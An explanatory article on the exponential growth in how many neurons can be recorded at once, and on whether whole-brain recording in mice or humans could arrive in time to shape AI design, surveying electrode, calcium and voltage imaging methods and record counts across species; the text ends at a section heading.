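# The trend in neuron recording and whether whole brains can be recorded in time to matter for AI

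## What it means to record every neuron in a brain

Neural recording is the measurement of nerve-cell activity in a living animal. When researchers first recorded single cells in the brain in the 1950s, they could follow one or a few at a time. The largest recordings now cover about a million neurons in one mouse, at a couple of frames per second. The number of neurons recorded has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven years by the best-known estimate. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) say that whether we can expect to record every neuron in a brain simultaneously depends on the brain's size and physical properties. If recording capacity keeps growing as it has, when could researchers record a whole mouse or human brain, and would that be soon enough to shape AI?

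People working on AI are interested in whole-brain recording because they hope brains hold lessons for AI design. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, suggested that reproducing brains in computers could lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also mentions the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align with human values. It is unclear whether brain-inspired AI, meaning AI whose design borrows from findings about how brains compute, needs a recording of every neuron, which is a separate question from whether such a recording is possible.

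### Neurons and spikes

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane and passes signals to other neurons, mostly at junctions called synapses. Inputs at the synapses push the voltage up or down a little. When it rises far enough, most neurons fire a spike, or action potential, which is an electrical pulse lasting one or two milliseconds. The physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded such pulses from a single sensory nerve fibre in the 1920s and found that a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent. In mice, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, some neurons fire less than once in a thousand seconds and others fifty times a second or more. Models of energy use in the rodent cortex assume an average of about four spikes a second. To catch every spike, a recording therefore has to sample each neuron hundreds of times a second, even though most samples will contain no spike.

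The number of neurons recorded simultaneously, meaning measured individually in one animal over the same period, has grown exponentially. Totals summed over many sessions can be far larger. One dataset from electrode probes holds more than 200,000 recorded units (signals attributed to single neurons), but they come from 81 mice, and a single session yields hundreds or perhaps a few thousand. Simultaneous recording matters because some brain activity is visible only in the relations between neurons. Urai and colleagues give the example of replay in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, where cells that fired in order as an animal moved through a place later fire in sequence again. Detecting replay requires measuring the relative timing of many cells to within tens of milliseconds.

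### Electrodes, calcium and voltage

Electrode recording, or electrophysiology, measures spikes as voltage changes at metal or silicon contacts close to neurons. Arrays of contacts take 10,000 to 50,000 samples per second, enough to trace the shape of a spike. The best-known device is the Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). A version that surgeons have used in patients has 960 contacts along 10 millimetres and reads 384 of them at a time. One contact picks up several neurons, so software has to assign each spike to a cell, a step called spike sorting. It still needs much manual correction, and it favours cells with large or frequent spikes. Many arrays stay near the surface of the brain, but Neuropixels probes have reached the midbrain of mice. Recording widely is harder than recording deep, because a probe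 registers only the neurons beside its track, about 100 at most from one insertion in the human patients. Every needle also damages tissue as it goes in, and the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded is called the butcher number.

Calcium imaging uses a microscope instead. Researchers engineer neurons to make a fluorescent protein, usually a variant of GCaMP, which brightens when it binds calcium. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so a firing neuron glows, and a microscope can film thousands of neurons through a window in the skull. The signal is indirect and slow. With the variant GCaMP7f, the glow takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its height and about 150 to fall halfway back, so spikes a few milliseconds apart merge into a single rise in brightness. The newer jGCaMP8f rises in 2 to 7 milliseconds but still takes about 40 to fade by half. The microscope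 adds further delay, since a typical one films a single plane 30 times per second but a volume of several planes only 1 to 5 times per second. Urai and colleagues therefore consider calcium imaging only a coarse proxy for the timing and rate of spikes.

Depth is the other limit, because tissue scatters light. Conventional fluorescence microscopy, in which one photon excites each fluorescent molecule, reaches 200 to 300 micrometres. Two-photon microscopy uses two infrared photons per molecule, which scatter less, and reaches 600 to 800 micrometres. Three-photon microscopy reaches 1 to 1.3 millimetres. A mouse brain has a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, equal to a cube more than 7 millimetres on each side, so most of it is too deep to film from the surface.

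In voltage imaging, the fluorescent indicator responds directly to the membrane voltage. It can show single spikes, as well as small changes below the spike threshold that calcium indicators miss, including inhibitory inputs. Wang, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *High-Speed Optical Microscopy for Neural Voltage Imaging*, report that spikes are 100 to 1,000 times faster than calcium signals, so experimenters film at more than 300 frames per second and preferably at 1,000 or above. At 1,000 frames per second, the camera has one millisecond to collect light for each frame, compared with 33 milliseconds at the 30 frames per second of ordinary calcium imaging. The light is also limited because the indicator works only in the thin cell membrane, which holds little of it. Stronger illumination helps, but it bleaches the indicator and can damage tissue, and sessions typically last minutes, whereas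 calcium imaging can run for hours. Wang and colleagues describe a one-photon method that reaches 300 micrometres, about layer three of the cortex's six layers, by aiming light only at chosen neurons.

### The three demands of full capture

A full capture is a recording that covers more than 90% of the neurons in a brain, separates each neuron from its neighbours, and resolves single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues adopted the 90% threshold because researchers use the phrase "whole brain" inconsistently. By their account, no method had met all three criteria in any organism as of September 2025.

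A recording can meet one requirement and fail the others. In 2013 Ahrens and colleagues filmed about 80,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, whose brain is transparent, and could tell individual cells apart. They covered about 80 to 90% of the brain, just under the threshold, but took only about one picture a second. Each Purkinje cell in the larva's cerebellum fires around nine simple spikes in that time, and a single frame of a slow calcium signal cannot show how many there were or when each occurred.

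Recording bandwidth combines coverage and speed by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the samples taken of each per second. The sampling rate is capped at 200 per second so that the very high rates of electrodes do not dominate the comparison. A million neurons recorded at 2 frames per second give a bandwidth of 2 million samples per second, while two thousand neurons recorded with electrodes count at the full 200 and give 400,000. Recording all 70 million neurons of a mouse at the capped rate would give 14 billion. The measure is useful for tracking progress across methods, but a high bandwidth does not guarantee that single spikes are visible, because a large number of neurons can make up for a slow camera.

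The definition of full capture also sets no minimum duration, so ten seconds from an anaesthetised animal would qualify. In practice, recordings last minutes or hours, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate is at least two to three orders of magnitude short of a lifetime. Most large recordings require the animal's head to be immobile. The definition does not cover chemical signals either, such as neuropeptides, small proteins that alter how neurons respond over seconds to hours. Researchers have fluorescent sensors for only a small fraction of them.

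### How many neurons there are

Coverage of 90% means recording very different numbers of neurons in different animals. The counts below are the usual ones for five species that neuroscientists study heavily. They match those of Zanichelli and colleagues except for the worm. The standard figure for the adult hermaphrodite is 302, which Zanichelli and colleagues round to 300.

| Animal | Neurons | How counts vary |
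|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm 1 mm long | 302 | Males have about 80 more |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Adults have about 10 million |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Estimates for the brain run from 130,000 to 140,000; the nerve cord brings the total to about 166,000 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Adult estimates run from 63 to 70 million, without the spinal cord |
| Human | about 86 billion | About 69 billion are in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex |

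The definition fits the worm badly because only a few of its neurons appear to spike, while most seem to signal through graded changes in voltage. For the worm, the definition has to require recording voltage changes at comparable speed instead of single spikes.

In mammals, a threshold based on the share of neurons recorded is a problem because neurons are distributed unevenly across the brain. About 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. Only about 8.6 million are in the neocortex, the outer sheet that handles much of perception and planning. A complete recording of the mouse neocortex would therefore cover about 12% of the brain's neurons, far short of full capture. Conversely, a recording could miss just under 7 million neurons and pass the 90% threshold, yet lack four-fifths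 of the neocortex. Researchers who want to know how the cortex computes might reasonably aim to record only the neocortex, which in the mouse is a target about eight times smaller.

### Recording activity and mapping structure

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers fix the brain of a dead animal with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. They can take as long as they need to image fixed tissue, but they have to record a living brain's activity as it happens. Recording has therefore progressed more slowly than mapping. White and colleagues published the worm's connectome, assembled from several animals, in 1986, but nearly forty years later nobody had a large dataset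 of activity covering 90% of its neurons.

A map of a brain's wiring and a recording of its activity cannot substitute for each other. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside synapses. Wiring cannot reliably be inferred from activity either, since different circuits can produce the same pattern of activity.

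Whole brain emulation needs both a connectome and recordings of neural activity. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The recordings supply values that a connectome lacks, such as firing rates, and are then used to test whether the finished model behaves like the original brain. A digital twin is a less ambitious model that is trained on recordings to predict how particular neurons will respond to new input, and its internal workings don't have to resemble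 the brain's.

The brain scans used in hospitals do not count towards full capture. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp hundreds of times a second, but the skull blurs the signal over a centimetre or more, and each reading pools millions of neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain by tracking oxygen in the blood. Even at a fine resolution of one cubic millimetre, it averages tens of thousands of neurons. The blood also takes about ten seconds to respond and recover, and a listener can hear more than twenty words in that time.

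### Doubling times and the AI-relevant timescale

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is how long it takes to double. If researchers can record 1,000 neurons today and the doubling time is seven years, they can record 2,000 in seven years, 4,000 in fourteen, and just over a million in seventy, after ten doublings. In general, going from *A* neurons to *B* takes log₂(*B*/*A*) doublings, and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait. The doubling time therefore matters more than the size of the target. Doubling the target adds only one doubling, but with a doubling time of two years instead of seven, researchers could record a million neurons in twenty years. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain, or roughly ten doublings, so on a seven-year trend researchers would record every neuron in a human brain about seventy years after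 doing so in a mouse.

The AI-relevant timescale for judging those waits is the period in which forecasters currently expect AI to match people at most cognitive work, roughly the late 2020s to 2050. A recording would have to come well before such AI to influence how it is built, because researchers would need time to analyse the data and turn whatever they found into a working design.

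## Surveys of how many neurons have been recorded at once

The seven-year doubling time comes from *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011), a short paper about which statistical methods would suit much larger recordings. To show how fast recordings were growing, Stevenson and Kording collected the number of simultaneously recorded neurons from 56 studies going back to the 1950s. Neuroscientists now often call this trend a Moore's law for their field, after the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

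### The 2011 survey

In *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Musacchio describes the original paper as a systematic survey of the electrophysiology literature that plotted the largest neuron counts reported in each era. It covered 56 studies over five decades, or only about one a year. Musacchio says the sample included optical techniques, but Urai and colleagues, who replotted the original points, treat all of them as electrode recordings.

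Stevenson and Kording plotted each count against its publication date on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line has the form log₂ *N* = *a* + *t*/*T*, where *N* is the number of neurons, *t* is the year, *a* is a constant and *T* is the doubling time. The best fit was a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years, or growth of about 10% a year. Over fifty years, that multiplies the count by about 110, or by 85 to 140 across the stated margin. This agrees with the original graph, where the marked scale runs from 1 neuron to 100 (reprinted in IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine, 2019).

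This kind of fit gives every study equal weight, so a 1960s paper with two neurons affects the line as much as a 2000s paper with two hundred. The margin of 0.4 years measures how precisely the past studies determine the slope. It does not account for the possibility that growth will speed up or stop.

According to Musacchio's account of the paper, the growth came from better electrodes, made possible partly by automated silicon processing, and from denser wiring. Laboratories also got hardware that could take in, transfer and store more data. These improvements depended on one another, since extra contacts on a probe are useless if the computer cannot handle the data. Stevenson and Kording also listed obstacles, including the tissue that electrodes push aside, the toxicity and bleaching of fluorescent indicators, and the difficulty of spike sorting. They conceded that extending the trend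 to all of the roughly 100 billion neurons then attributed to the human brain sounded absurd, but noted that forecasts about computers had once sounded absurd too.

### The prediction of 1,000 neurons

Stevenson and Kording predicted that if the trend continued, physiologists should be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years (by 2026), so the prediction can now be checked.

Fifteen years is just over two doublings at their rate, or a factor of about four, so a forecast of 1,000 implies a starting point of about 250. The best commercial probes of 2010 recorded only about 100 neurons at a time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Eavesdropping on the Brain With 10,000 Electrodes*, an article by one of the developers of Neuropixels. At the same rate, 100 would grow to only about 400. Stevenson and Kording were probably thinking of larger recordings than those probes could make.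 Musacchio reports that they considered 1,000 neurons feasible even in 2011, given existing arrays of microwires (fine metal wires used as electrodes) and rapid progress in two- and three-photon calcium imaging.

In 2017, laboratories using electrodes were not yet routinely recording from thousands of neurons. Simons Foundation's *Coming Soon* (2017), an article from a private funder of research, presents such recording as a near prospect. It follows Jason Chung, a graduate student at the University of California, San Francisco, through an 18-hour operation on a rat. He made ten small openings in the skull and put one or more 64-electrode probes through each, implanting more than 1,000 electrodes and aiming to record hundreds of neurons.

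Neuropixels probes have since made it routine to record hundreds of neurons at once. The 2.0 version has 5,120 electrodes spread over four shanks, and two such probes are light enough for a freely moving mouse to carry. Together they have the 10,000 electrodes mentioned in the IEEE Spectrum headline, but they can record from only 768 at a time.

Reviews differ somewhat on how many neurons these probes record. *From calcium imaging to graph topology* gives hundreds of units per session in mice, and *Synthetic Data Resource and Benchmarks for Time Cell Analysis and Detection Algorithms* gives about 1,000. *From Neurons to Cognition* gives hundreds to thousands for electrode recording in general. Musacchio, writing in 2026, also considers hundreds to thousands routine, but includes optical imaging along with Neuropixels.

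The prediction was therefore right about what physiologists would be able to do. Laboratories can record 1,000 neurons by inserting several probes, and some have recorded 10,000 with two-photon imaging. The prediction was slightly optimistic if it meant an ordinary electrode experiment, in which one probe still records hundreds of neurons.

### Two datasets that continue the survey

Stevenson has kept adding to the survey on his lab's web page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which has the data, the code for the graph and a request that readers email him any study he has missed. The survey covers only electrophysiology and begins around 1950, when researchers started to use several electrodes at once. The page credits a 1983 review by Kruger with tracing the earliest simultaneous recording to Matthews, who recorded from a nerve in a frog's leg in 1929. Starting the survey then would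 add two decades in which the count barely rose, and so lengthen the doubling time.

xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, reports that Stevenson's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to about six years by 2021, most likely because the newer recordings lie above the 2011 trend line. The post also reports a refit of the electrode data, using a model that gives more weight to high counts, which produced an even shorter doubling time.

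Urai and colleagues extended Stevenson's dataset with optical recordings made with two-photon microscopes and light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer of tissue at a time. Urai released the data and code for anyone to reuse in *largescale_recordings* (2021). The graph shows the original 56 studies, the later electrode recordings and the optical ones, with horizontal lines for the number of neurons in each species' brain. The trend line is still the 2011 fit, extended to the present and beyond. Urai and colleagues write that the prediction "has been borne out", meaning that later electrode recordings have stayed close to this line. Because the line was fitted without those recordings, this is a stricter test than fitting a new line through all the points. Counts from calcium imaging have risen faster than the line.

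Opinions differ on whether electrode recording has sped up. Urai and colleagues say that Neuropixels accelerated the growth considerably. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, a 2024 review by the physicists Meshulam and Bialek, found that progress had kept essentially the same pace over the last decade. The difference is small over ten years, when the count grows 2.6-fold if it doubles every 7.4 years and 3.2-fold if it doubles every six. The second figure is about 24% higher, which is easy to miss on a logarithmic graph where studies from the same year can differ several-fold. Over fifty years, however, the faster rate gives roughly three times as many neurons, so the choice of rate matters a lot to anyone extrapolating the trend.

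Imaging may have grown faster partly for reasons outside neuroscience. The xcorr post points to makers of mobile phones, fibre-optic networks and LiDAR (a system that measures distance with laser light), whose demand has made good light sensors very cheap. Neuroscientists can benefit from that demand, but few other industries need a needle that detects spikes.

### Record counts and ordinary experiments

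Neither dataset is a random sample of each year's experiments. Stevenson and Kording were interested in high counts, and a reader is more likely to email Stevenson about a record than about a routine study with thirty neurons. The trend therefore describes what the best-equipped laboratories achieved, and typical experiments can lag decades behind.

For example, a researcher screwed 16 electrodes into a rat's brain for a study published in 1988, when recording from two cells at once was the norm, according to The Scientist's *New and Old Techniques in Modern Neuroscience*. A trend line that reaches 100 neurons in 2010 and doubles every 7.4 years passes through about 13 in 1988, more than six times the norm.

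A smooth exponential trend line hides plateaus as well as jumps, because records can run far ahead of it and then stall. *Reconstructing the engram* (1997) reports recording up to 100 neurons at once through 48 microwires in the brains of rats, when the trend line would give about 30. Thirteen years later, the best commercial probes could still record only about 100, though the comparison is rough because those probes were a different kind of device.

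Much of the recent growth comes from a single device, the Neuropixels probe. Earlier probes and wire bundles took up more room in the tissue for each contact, and they sent faint signals along wires to amplifiers outside the brain. Neuropixels probes have a thin shank and amplify and digitise signals on the probe itself, which reduces noise. They let many laboratories record several times as many neurons as before. These laboratories' studies appear as separate points on the graph, and an ordinary line fit treats them as independent evidence although they share one cause. They are therefore weak evidence that an equally good device will follow. The IEEE Spectrum article predicts a long period of "Moore's Law–like growth" for Neuropixels, but its author helped to develop the probe.

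The electrode data also mix recordings from living animals with recordings from tissue kept alive in a dish. Recording from a piece of retina with a flat electrode array is much easier than recording from the same number of cells deep in the brain of a moving animal, but both are measured only by the number of neurons recorded.

### What counts as a recorded neuron

The number of neurons counted in an electrode recording depends partly on the spike-sorting software. Musacchio describes how a recent program, Kilosort4, works. It first finds candidate spikes by comparing the voltage with simple template shapes, then removes the background and repeats the search with templates learned from the recording. Next it groups spikes that look alike across neighbouring contacts into clusters, and decides which clusters to merge. One test is whether the spikes in two clusters form distinct groups or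 vary continuously. Another is whether the merged cluster would contain spikes closer together than the refractory period, the brief time after each spike when a neuron cannot fire again. Spikes that close together must come from more than one cell.

Each cluster that survives these tests counts as a neuron. The count is too high if the program splits one cell's spikes into two clusters, and too low if it merges the spikes of two cells. Some errors are unavoidable because spikes from different neurons can have nearly the same shape. Urai and colleagues say the field has no consensus on how to sort spikes, so two laboratories could report different numbers of neurons from the same raw data.

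The neuron count in the 1997 rat study depends heavily on this step. About 86% of the 48 microwires, or 41 wires, picked up at least one neuron. The researchers distinguished an average of 2.3 neurons on each of these wires, for a total of about 95. More than half of those neurons were therefore counted separately only because someone judged that the spikes on one wire had different shapes.

In calcium imaging, neurons appear as separate bright shapes, which software outlines in the film. Neurons that never fire can still be visible and be counted, but electrodes cannot detect them, so the two methods count different populations. Urai and colleagues give an example from the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process input from the eyes. A team using Neuropixels found that up to 70% of neurons there responded to some part of a large set of visual stimuli. When de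 Vries and colleagues showed mice the same stimuli and recorded about 60,000 neurons by calcium imaging, many of the neurons did not respond to visual stimuli at all. Urai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to spike sorting, which tends to overstate the share of neurons that respond.

The two methods also measure different things about each neuron. Meshulam and Bialek note that an "active" neuron can be one that fires steadily over a good part of a second or one that produces a single spike in a very short window. They consider it essential to specify which definition applies before comparing theory with experiment. Electrodes can detect both kinds of activity, but most calcium imaging can detect only the first. Recording 1,000 neurons with electrodes therefore yields different information from recording 1,000 with a microscope, although both appear at the same height on the graph.

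The location of the neurons also matters, but neither the neuron count nor recording bandwidth, which corrects for differences in speed, takes it into account. The two-photon recordings of up to 10,000 neurons came from 0.3 cubic millimetres of tissue, less than a thousandth of a mouse brain's volume. A Neuropixels probe records far fewer neurons, but they lie along a track that can cross several regions, which is more useful for studying how those regions communicate.

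For some purposes, the neuron count understates progress. Kording (2011) notes in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons. A recording of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs and a recording of 1,000 contains 499,500, so a researcher who studies interactions gets about a hundred times as many pairs from ten times as many neurons. The researcher also has many more quantities to estimate, which is why Stevenson and Kording were concerned about methods of analysis.

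### The comparison with Moore's law

The number of neurons recorded at once has grown far more slowly than computer speed. Kording estimates that computers doubled in speed every two years. Fifty years at that rate is 25 doublings, or a more than 30-million-fold increase, compared with about 110-fold for neurons. The cost of sequencing DNA fell faster than either of these grew. Kording puts it at billions of dollars per human genome in 2003 and less than $2,000 at the end of 2011.

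According to the IEEE Spectrum article, microelectronics has shrunk every part of a brain probe, from the electrodes to the amplifiers and the wires. Smaller parts are less useful in a brain than on a chip, though. A manufacturer that shrinks its transistors can fit more of them into the same area and sell a better product, but when electrode contacts shrink, neurons stay the same size and distant ones stay out of range. To reach those, an experimenter has to insert more shanks, and each one displaces tissue. Chipmakers also had a vast market to pay for each new generation, while the customers for neural probes are mostly research laboratories.

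The trend Moore noticed in 1965 lasted because engineers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller. Musacchio says that Stevenson and Kording likewise presented their doubling time as an observation that depended on continued invention. Their seven-year figure is an average over microwires, silicon arrays and other devices, each with its own limits, and no known property of brains or electrodes makes seven years the natural interval.

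The rate could change if recording came to depend on a different industry. Kording suggested in 2011 that recording might one day advance as fast as DNA sequencing. He proposed giving each neuron an engineered version of DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA. This version would make more copying errors when the cell's calcium level was high. As it copied a known strand, the errors would record when the neuron had been active, and researchers could read that record by sequencing the copy. The number of neurons recorded would no longer depend on how many contacts fit on a needle. But nobody had yet made a polymerase that responded to neural activity, or shown that one could copy at a steady speed inside a resting neuron.

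## What the largest recordings capture today

As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could find no full recording of any animal's brain. The closest recordings covered about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish and about half in the worm *C. elegans*, and both were too slow to show single spikes. The largest recording in mice covers just over 1% of the brain's neurons, and the largest in people covers about one neuron in 860 million. In newer experiments, researchers have imaged deeper layers of the mouse cortex and tracked worms' behaviour while imaging their brains, but each experiment still covers only part of the nervous system.

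### Worms

The worm has only 302 neurons, the fewest of the five species, but its best recordings miss about half of them. About half lie in the head, and the rest are scattered along the body, out of view of a microscope aimed at the head. In 2023, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in each of roughly 60 freely crawling worms, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They imaged each worm's head 1.7 times per second for 16 minutes. Their calcium indicator glowed only in the cell nucleus, which makes brain-wide recording easier but blurs fast changes in activity.

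Movement is the main obstacle. In his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, explains that the worm's head is 50 micrometres across and swings nearly twice that distance every second. The body also bends into loops and waves that no current tracking software can follow. According to Schons, the best recordings capture half the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in moving ones. The figure for moving worms is lower than the 150 neurons that Atanas and colleagues followed, possibly because Schons counts only neurons that researchers could track reliably.

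One way to handle the movement is to hold only the head still. *Microfluidics-Enabled Simultaneous Imaging of Neural Activity and Behavior*, published in November 2025, describes a small chip that does this. A light-sheet microscope films the neurons in the head while an infrared camera films the worm's behaviour. Both recordings are high quality, but the worm cannot crawl anywhere.

### Zebrafish and voltage imaging

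Larval zebrafish are transparent and breathe through their skin for about their first 15 days. Researchers can therefore set a larva's head in agarose, a clear gel, and film the brain without paralysing or anaesthetising the animal. ZAPBench, a dataset Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, covers more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, sampled about once per second for two hours. The fish saw moving stripes, dots and flashes of light in nine tasks. Electrodes picked up signals in its motor nerves whenever it tried to swim, and the display responded as if the fish had moved.

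Faster recordings of the zebrafish brain cover fewer neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues list one calcium recording of about 40,000 neurons at 3.3 samples per second and another of about 6,000 at nearly 26. Multiplying neurons by rate gives about 130,000 and 155,000 samples per second, compared with 70,000 for ZAPBench. The faster of the two samples each neuron about 26 times as often as ZAPBench but collects only about twice as many samples per second in total, because it covers far fewer neurons.

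Voltage imaging has done much better. In 2023 Zeguan Wang and colleagues recorded about 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, or 25 to 33% of a larval zebrafish's brain, more than 200 times per second. The method works in four steps:

1. Researchers engineer fish whose neurons make a voltage indicator.
2. They fix a larva's head under a light-sheet microscope, in which a camera photographs each illuminated layer from another angle.
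3. The microscope moves through the brain layer by layer. In a technique called remote refocusing, optical parts away from the fish shift the focus, so the heavy lens next to the animal can stay still.
4. Software outlines each cell, measures its brightness in every picture and marks sudden changes as spikes.

The third step has to be extremely fast, because at 200 volumes per second the microscope has 5 milliseconds to image the whole brain. If it divides the brain into ten layers and photographs them in turn, each layer gets half a millisecond. Very little light reaches the camera in that time. The brightness of a voltage indicator also changes by only 2 to 50% for a 100-millivolt change in voltage, roughly the size of a spike, whereas a calcium indicator's brightness can change by more than 1,000%.

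Two hundred samples per second is probably fast enough for most neurons in a zebrafish larva. Spikes last only one or two milliseconds, but most voltage indicators take 2 to 10 milliseconds to respond, so a spike's trace can still be visible in the next picture. The motor neurons that drive swimming fire in bursts at 40 to 50 spikes per second, which leaves time for at least four pictures between one spike and the next. The recording therefore comes close to meeting two of the three requirements for full capture, separating neurons and resolving their spikes. It falls short on the third, coverage, where calcium imaging does best. The data come from a single fish, so it is unclear how reliably other laboratories could repeat the result.

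### Fruit flies

A fruit fly has only slightly more neurons than a larval zebrafish, but its brain is much harder to film. The air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through the tissue, called tracheae, scatter and distort light. Two-photon microscopes reach 600 to 800 micrometres into a mouse's brain, but they often produce poor images beyond 100 micrometres in a fly with its outer shell intact. Removing the shell and the tubes near the surface extends the range to between 120 and 245 micrometres.

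Claims of whole-brain imaging in flies usually refer to the volume of tissue filmed, and it may not be possible to separate the neurons in that volume. In 2025 Gauthey and colleagues filmed a volume as large as the whole fly brain 28 times per second, after surgically removing tracheae. The smallest detail they could resolve was about 1 micrometre wide and 10 micrometres deep. Most cell bodies in the central brain are only 2 to 6 micrometres across, so one sample can mix light from several of them. Schaffer and colleagues resolved single cells at 8 to 12 samples per second, but only in the upper third of the brain, and they had trouble separating neurons in its deeper parts.

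Light-field microscopy is faster still because it captures a whole volume in one exposure, without scanning through the layers. It has imaged most of a fly's brain about 100 times per second, but the images were too coarse to identify individual cells. *Snapshot 3D at the speed frontier*, a review published in July 2026, reports progress in using the method on deeper tissue and freely moving animals. One version records thousands of neurons in the mouse cortex almost simultaneously.

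Researchers might be able to avoid the tracheae. A fly's cell bodies form a rind around its brain, while the fibres that connect them run through the middle. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest filming the rind in a living fly and then mapping the same brain after death to identify each cell. They expect this could come close to whole-brain coverage with ordinary one- or two-photon microscopes.

### Mice and light beads microscopy

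The largest recording of individual neurons in any animal comes from the mouse cortex. *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution* (Demas, Manley and colleagues, 2021) reports filming about a million neurons roughly twice per second in a slab of cortex 5.4 by 6 millimetres across and half a millimetre deep. These neurons make up about 1.4% of those in the mouse brain, or about 12% of those in its neocortex.

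An ordinary two-photon microscope focuses its laser on one point at a time, so filming a large volume is slow. Demas and colleagues used light beads microscopy, which measures 30 depths almost at once. *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation*, a 2022 review, explains the optics. A strong laser pulse travels 30 times round a loop of lenses and mirrors. On each trip, a partly reflecting mirror lets a fraction of the pulse out towards the brain. The loop shifts the focus slightly each time, so every fraction reaches a different depth. The pulse also weakens with each trip, and the designers matched this loss to the scattering in brain tissue, so that the strongest fractions go deepest.

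The 30 fractions, or light beads, reach the brain one after another. Each makes the calcium indicator at its own depth glow for a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and when the glow reaches the detector shows which depth it came from. The glow must fade before the next bead arrives, or light from the two depths would mix, and this limits the method's speed. The microscope samples 141 million points per second, or one every 7 nanoseconds. At two volumes per second, that is about 70 million points per volume, or 70 for each of the million neurons, including the points that fall between cells.

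Demas and colleagues also recorded more than 200,000 neurons in a smaller volume at about 5 samples per second. Some later accounts overstate the speed of the million-neuron recording, which was about two samples per second. Schons, for example, gives about 20. At two samples per second, a neuron firing at the cortical average of four spikes per second would fire about twice between samples.

Other experiments have recorded fewer neurons but gone deeper or run for longer. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo*, published in December 2025, reports recording 14,005 neurons through the full depth of an awake mouse's visual cortex, at 2.7 volumes per second. The recording reached about 750 micrometres below the surface, into the sixth and deepest layer. The MICrONS consortium, which combined activity recordings with a wiring map of the same tissue, filmed a mouse's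 visual cortex for nearly 20 hours, in fourteen 80-minute sessions over six days. Together, the sessions covered about 75,000 neurons.

During such recordings, mice usually run on a treadmill with their heads clamped in place. Some experiments add a virtual-reality display so that the mouse can navigate or make decisions. Engineers have also built microscopes light enough for freely moving mice to carry. One of these, MINI2P, weighs less than 3 grams and films about 1,000 neurons, a thousandth of the number recorded with light beads microscopy. Voltage imaging in mice captures even fewer neurons. A 2024 recording captured just over 300 spiking neurons at 400 samples per second for more than 20 minutes.

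### Neuropixels probes in mice and people

Electrodes are still the most dependable way to record single spikes in mammals. An experimenter lowers a Neuropixels probe, which is a silicon needle, into the brain through a small opening in the skull. When a neuron fires, current crosses its membrane and slightly changes the voltage in the surrounding fluid. Contacts near the cell detect a larger change than those further away, so each neuron produces a characteristic pattern across several contacts. Switches in the probe connect 384 of the contacts to the recording circuits, and the experimenter can select a different group without moving the needle. The digitised signals then go to a computer for spike sorting.

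A probe that reads 384 contacts, typically 30,000 times per second each, produces 11.5 million readings per second. Software usually extracts the spikes of a few hundred neurons from these readings. Using several probes at once captures more neurons, and the Allen Institute has used up to six in one mouse.

Researchers can cover far more of the brain by combining many experiments. Eleven laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, inserted Neuropixels probes 547 times in 115 mice, all trained on the same task. The recordings cover 267 brain areas, including deep regions that light cannot reach. They show what neurons in each area tend to do during the task, but not how all those areas acted together in one mouse.

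Human recordings rely entirely on electrodes, because imaging single neurons would require genetically engineering a person's brain cells. Surgeons have inserted Neuropixels probes in patients who were already undergoing brain operations. Chung and colleagues recorded 596 neurons across eight patients, with up to about 100 recorded at once. These recordings last 10 to 20 minutes, and software has to correct for the brain moving with each heartbeat and breath.

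Permanent implants can record for much longer. The Utah array, a grid of 96 stiff silicon electrodes, has worked in some patients for years but typically picks up well under 150 separate neurons. Neuralink, a company that develops brain implants, uses a device with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, inserted by a robot. As with other electrode arrays, the number of neurons it records can differ from the number of electrodes. As of 2025, three people with paralysis had used the device to control computers for more than 4,900 hours in total. It works wirelessly, so they can use it in daily life. In one of the three, some threads pulled back out of the brain after surgery, and engineers had to adjust the software to compensate.

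### Comparing recordings by bandwidth

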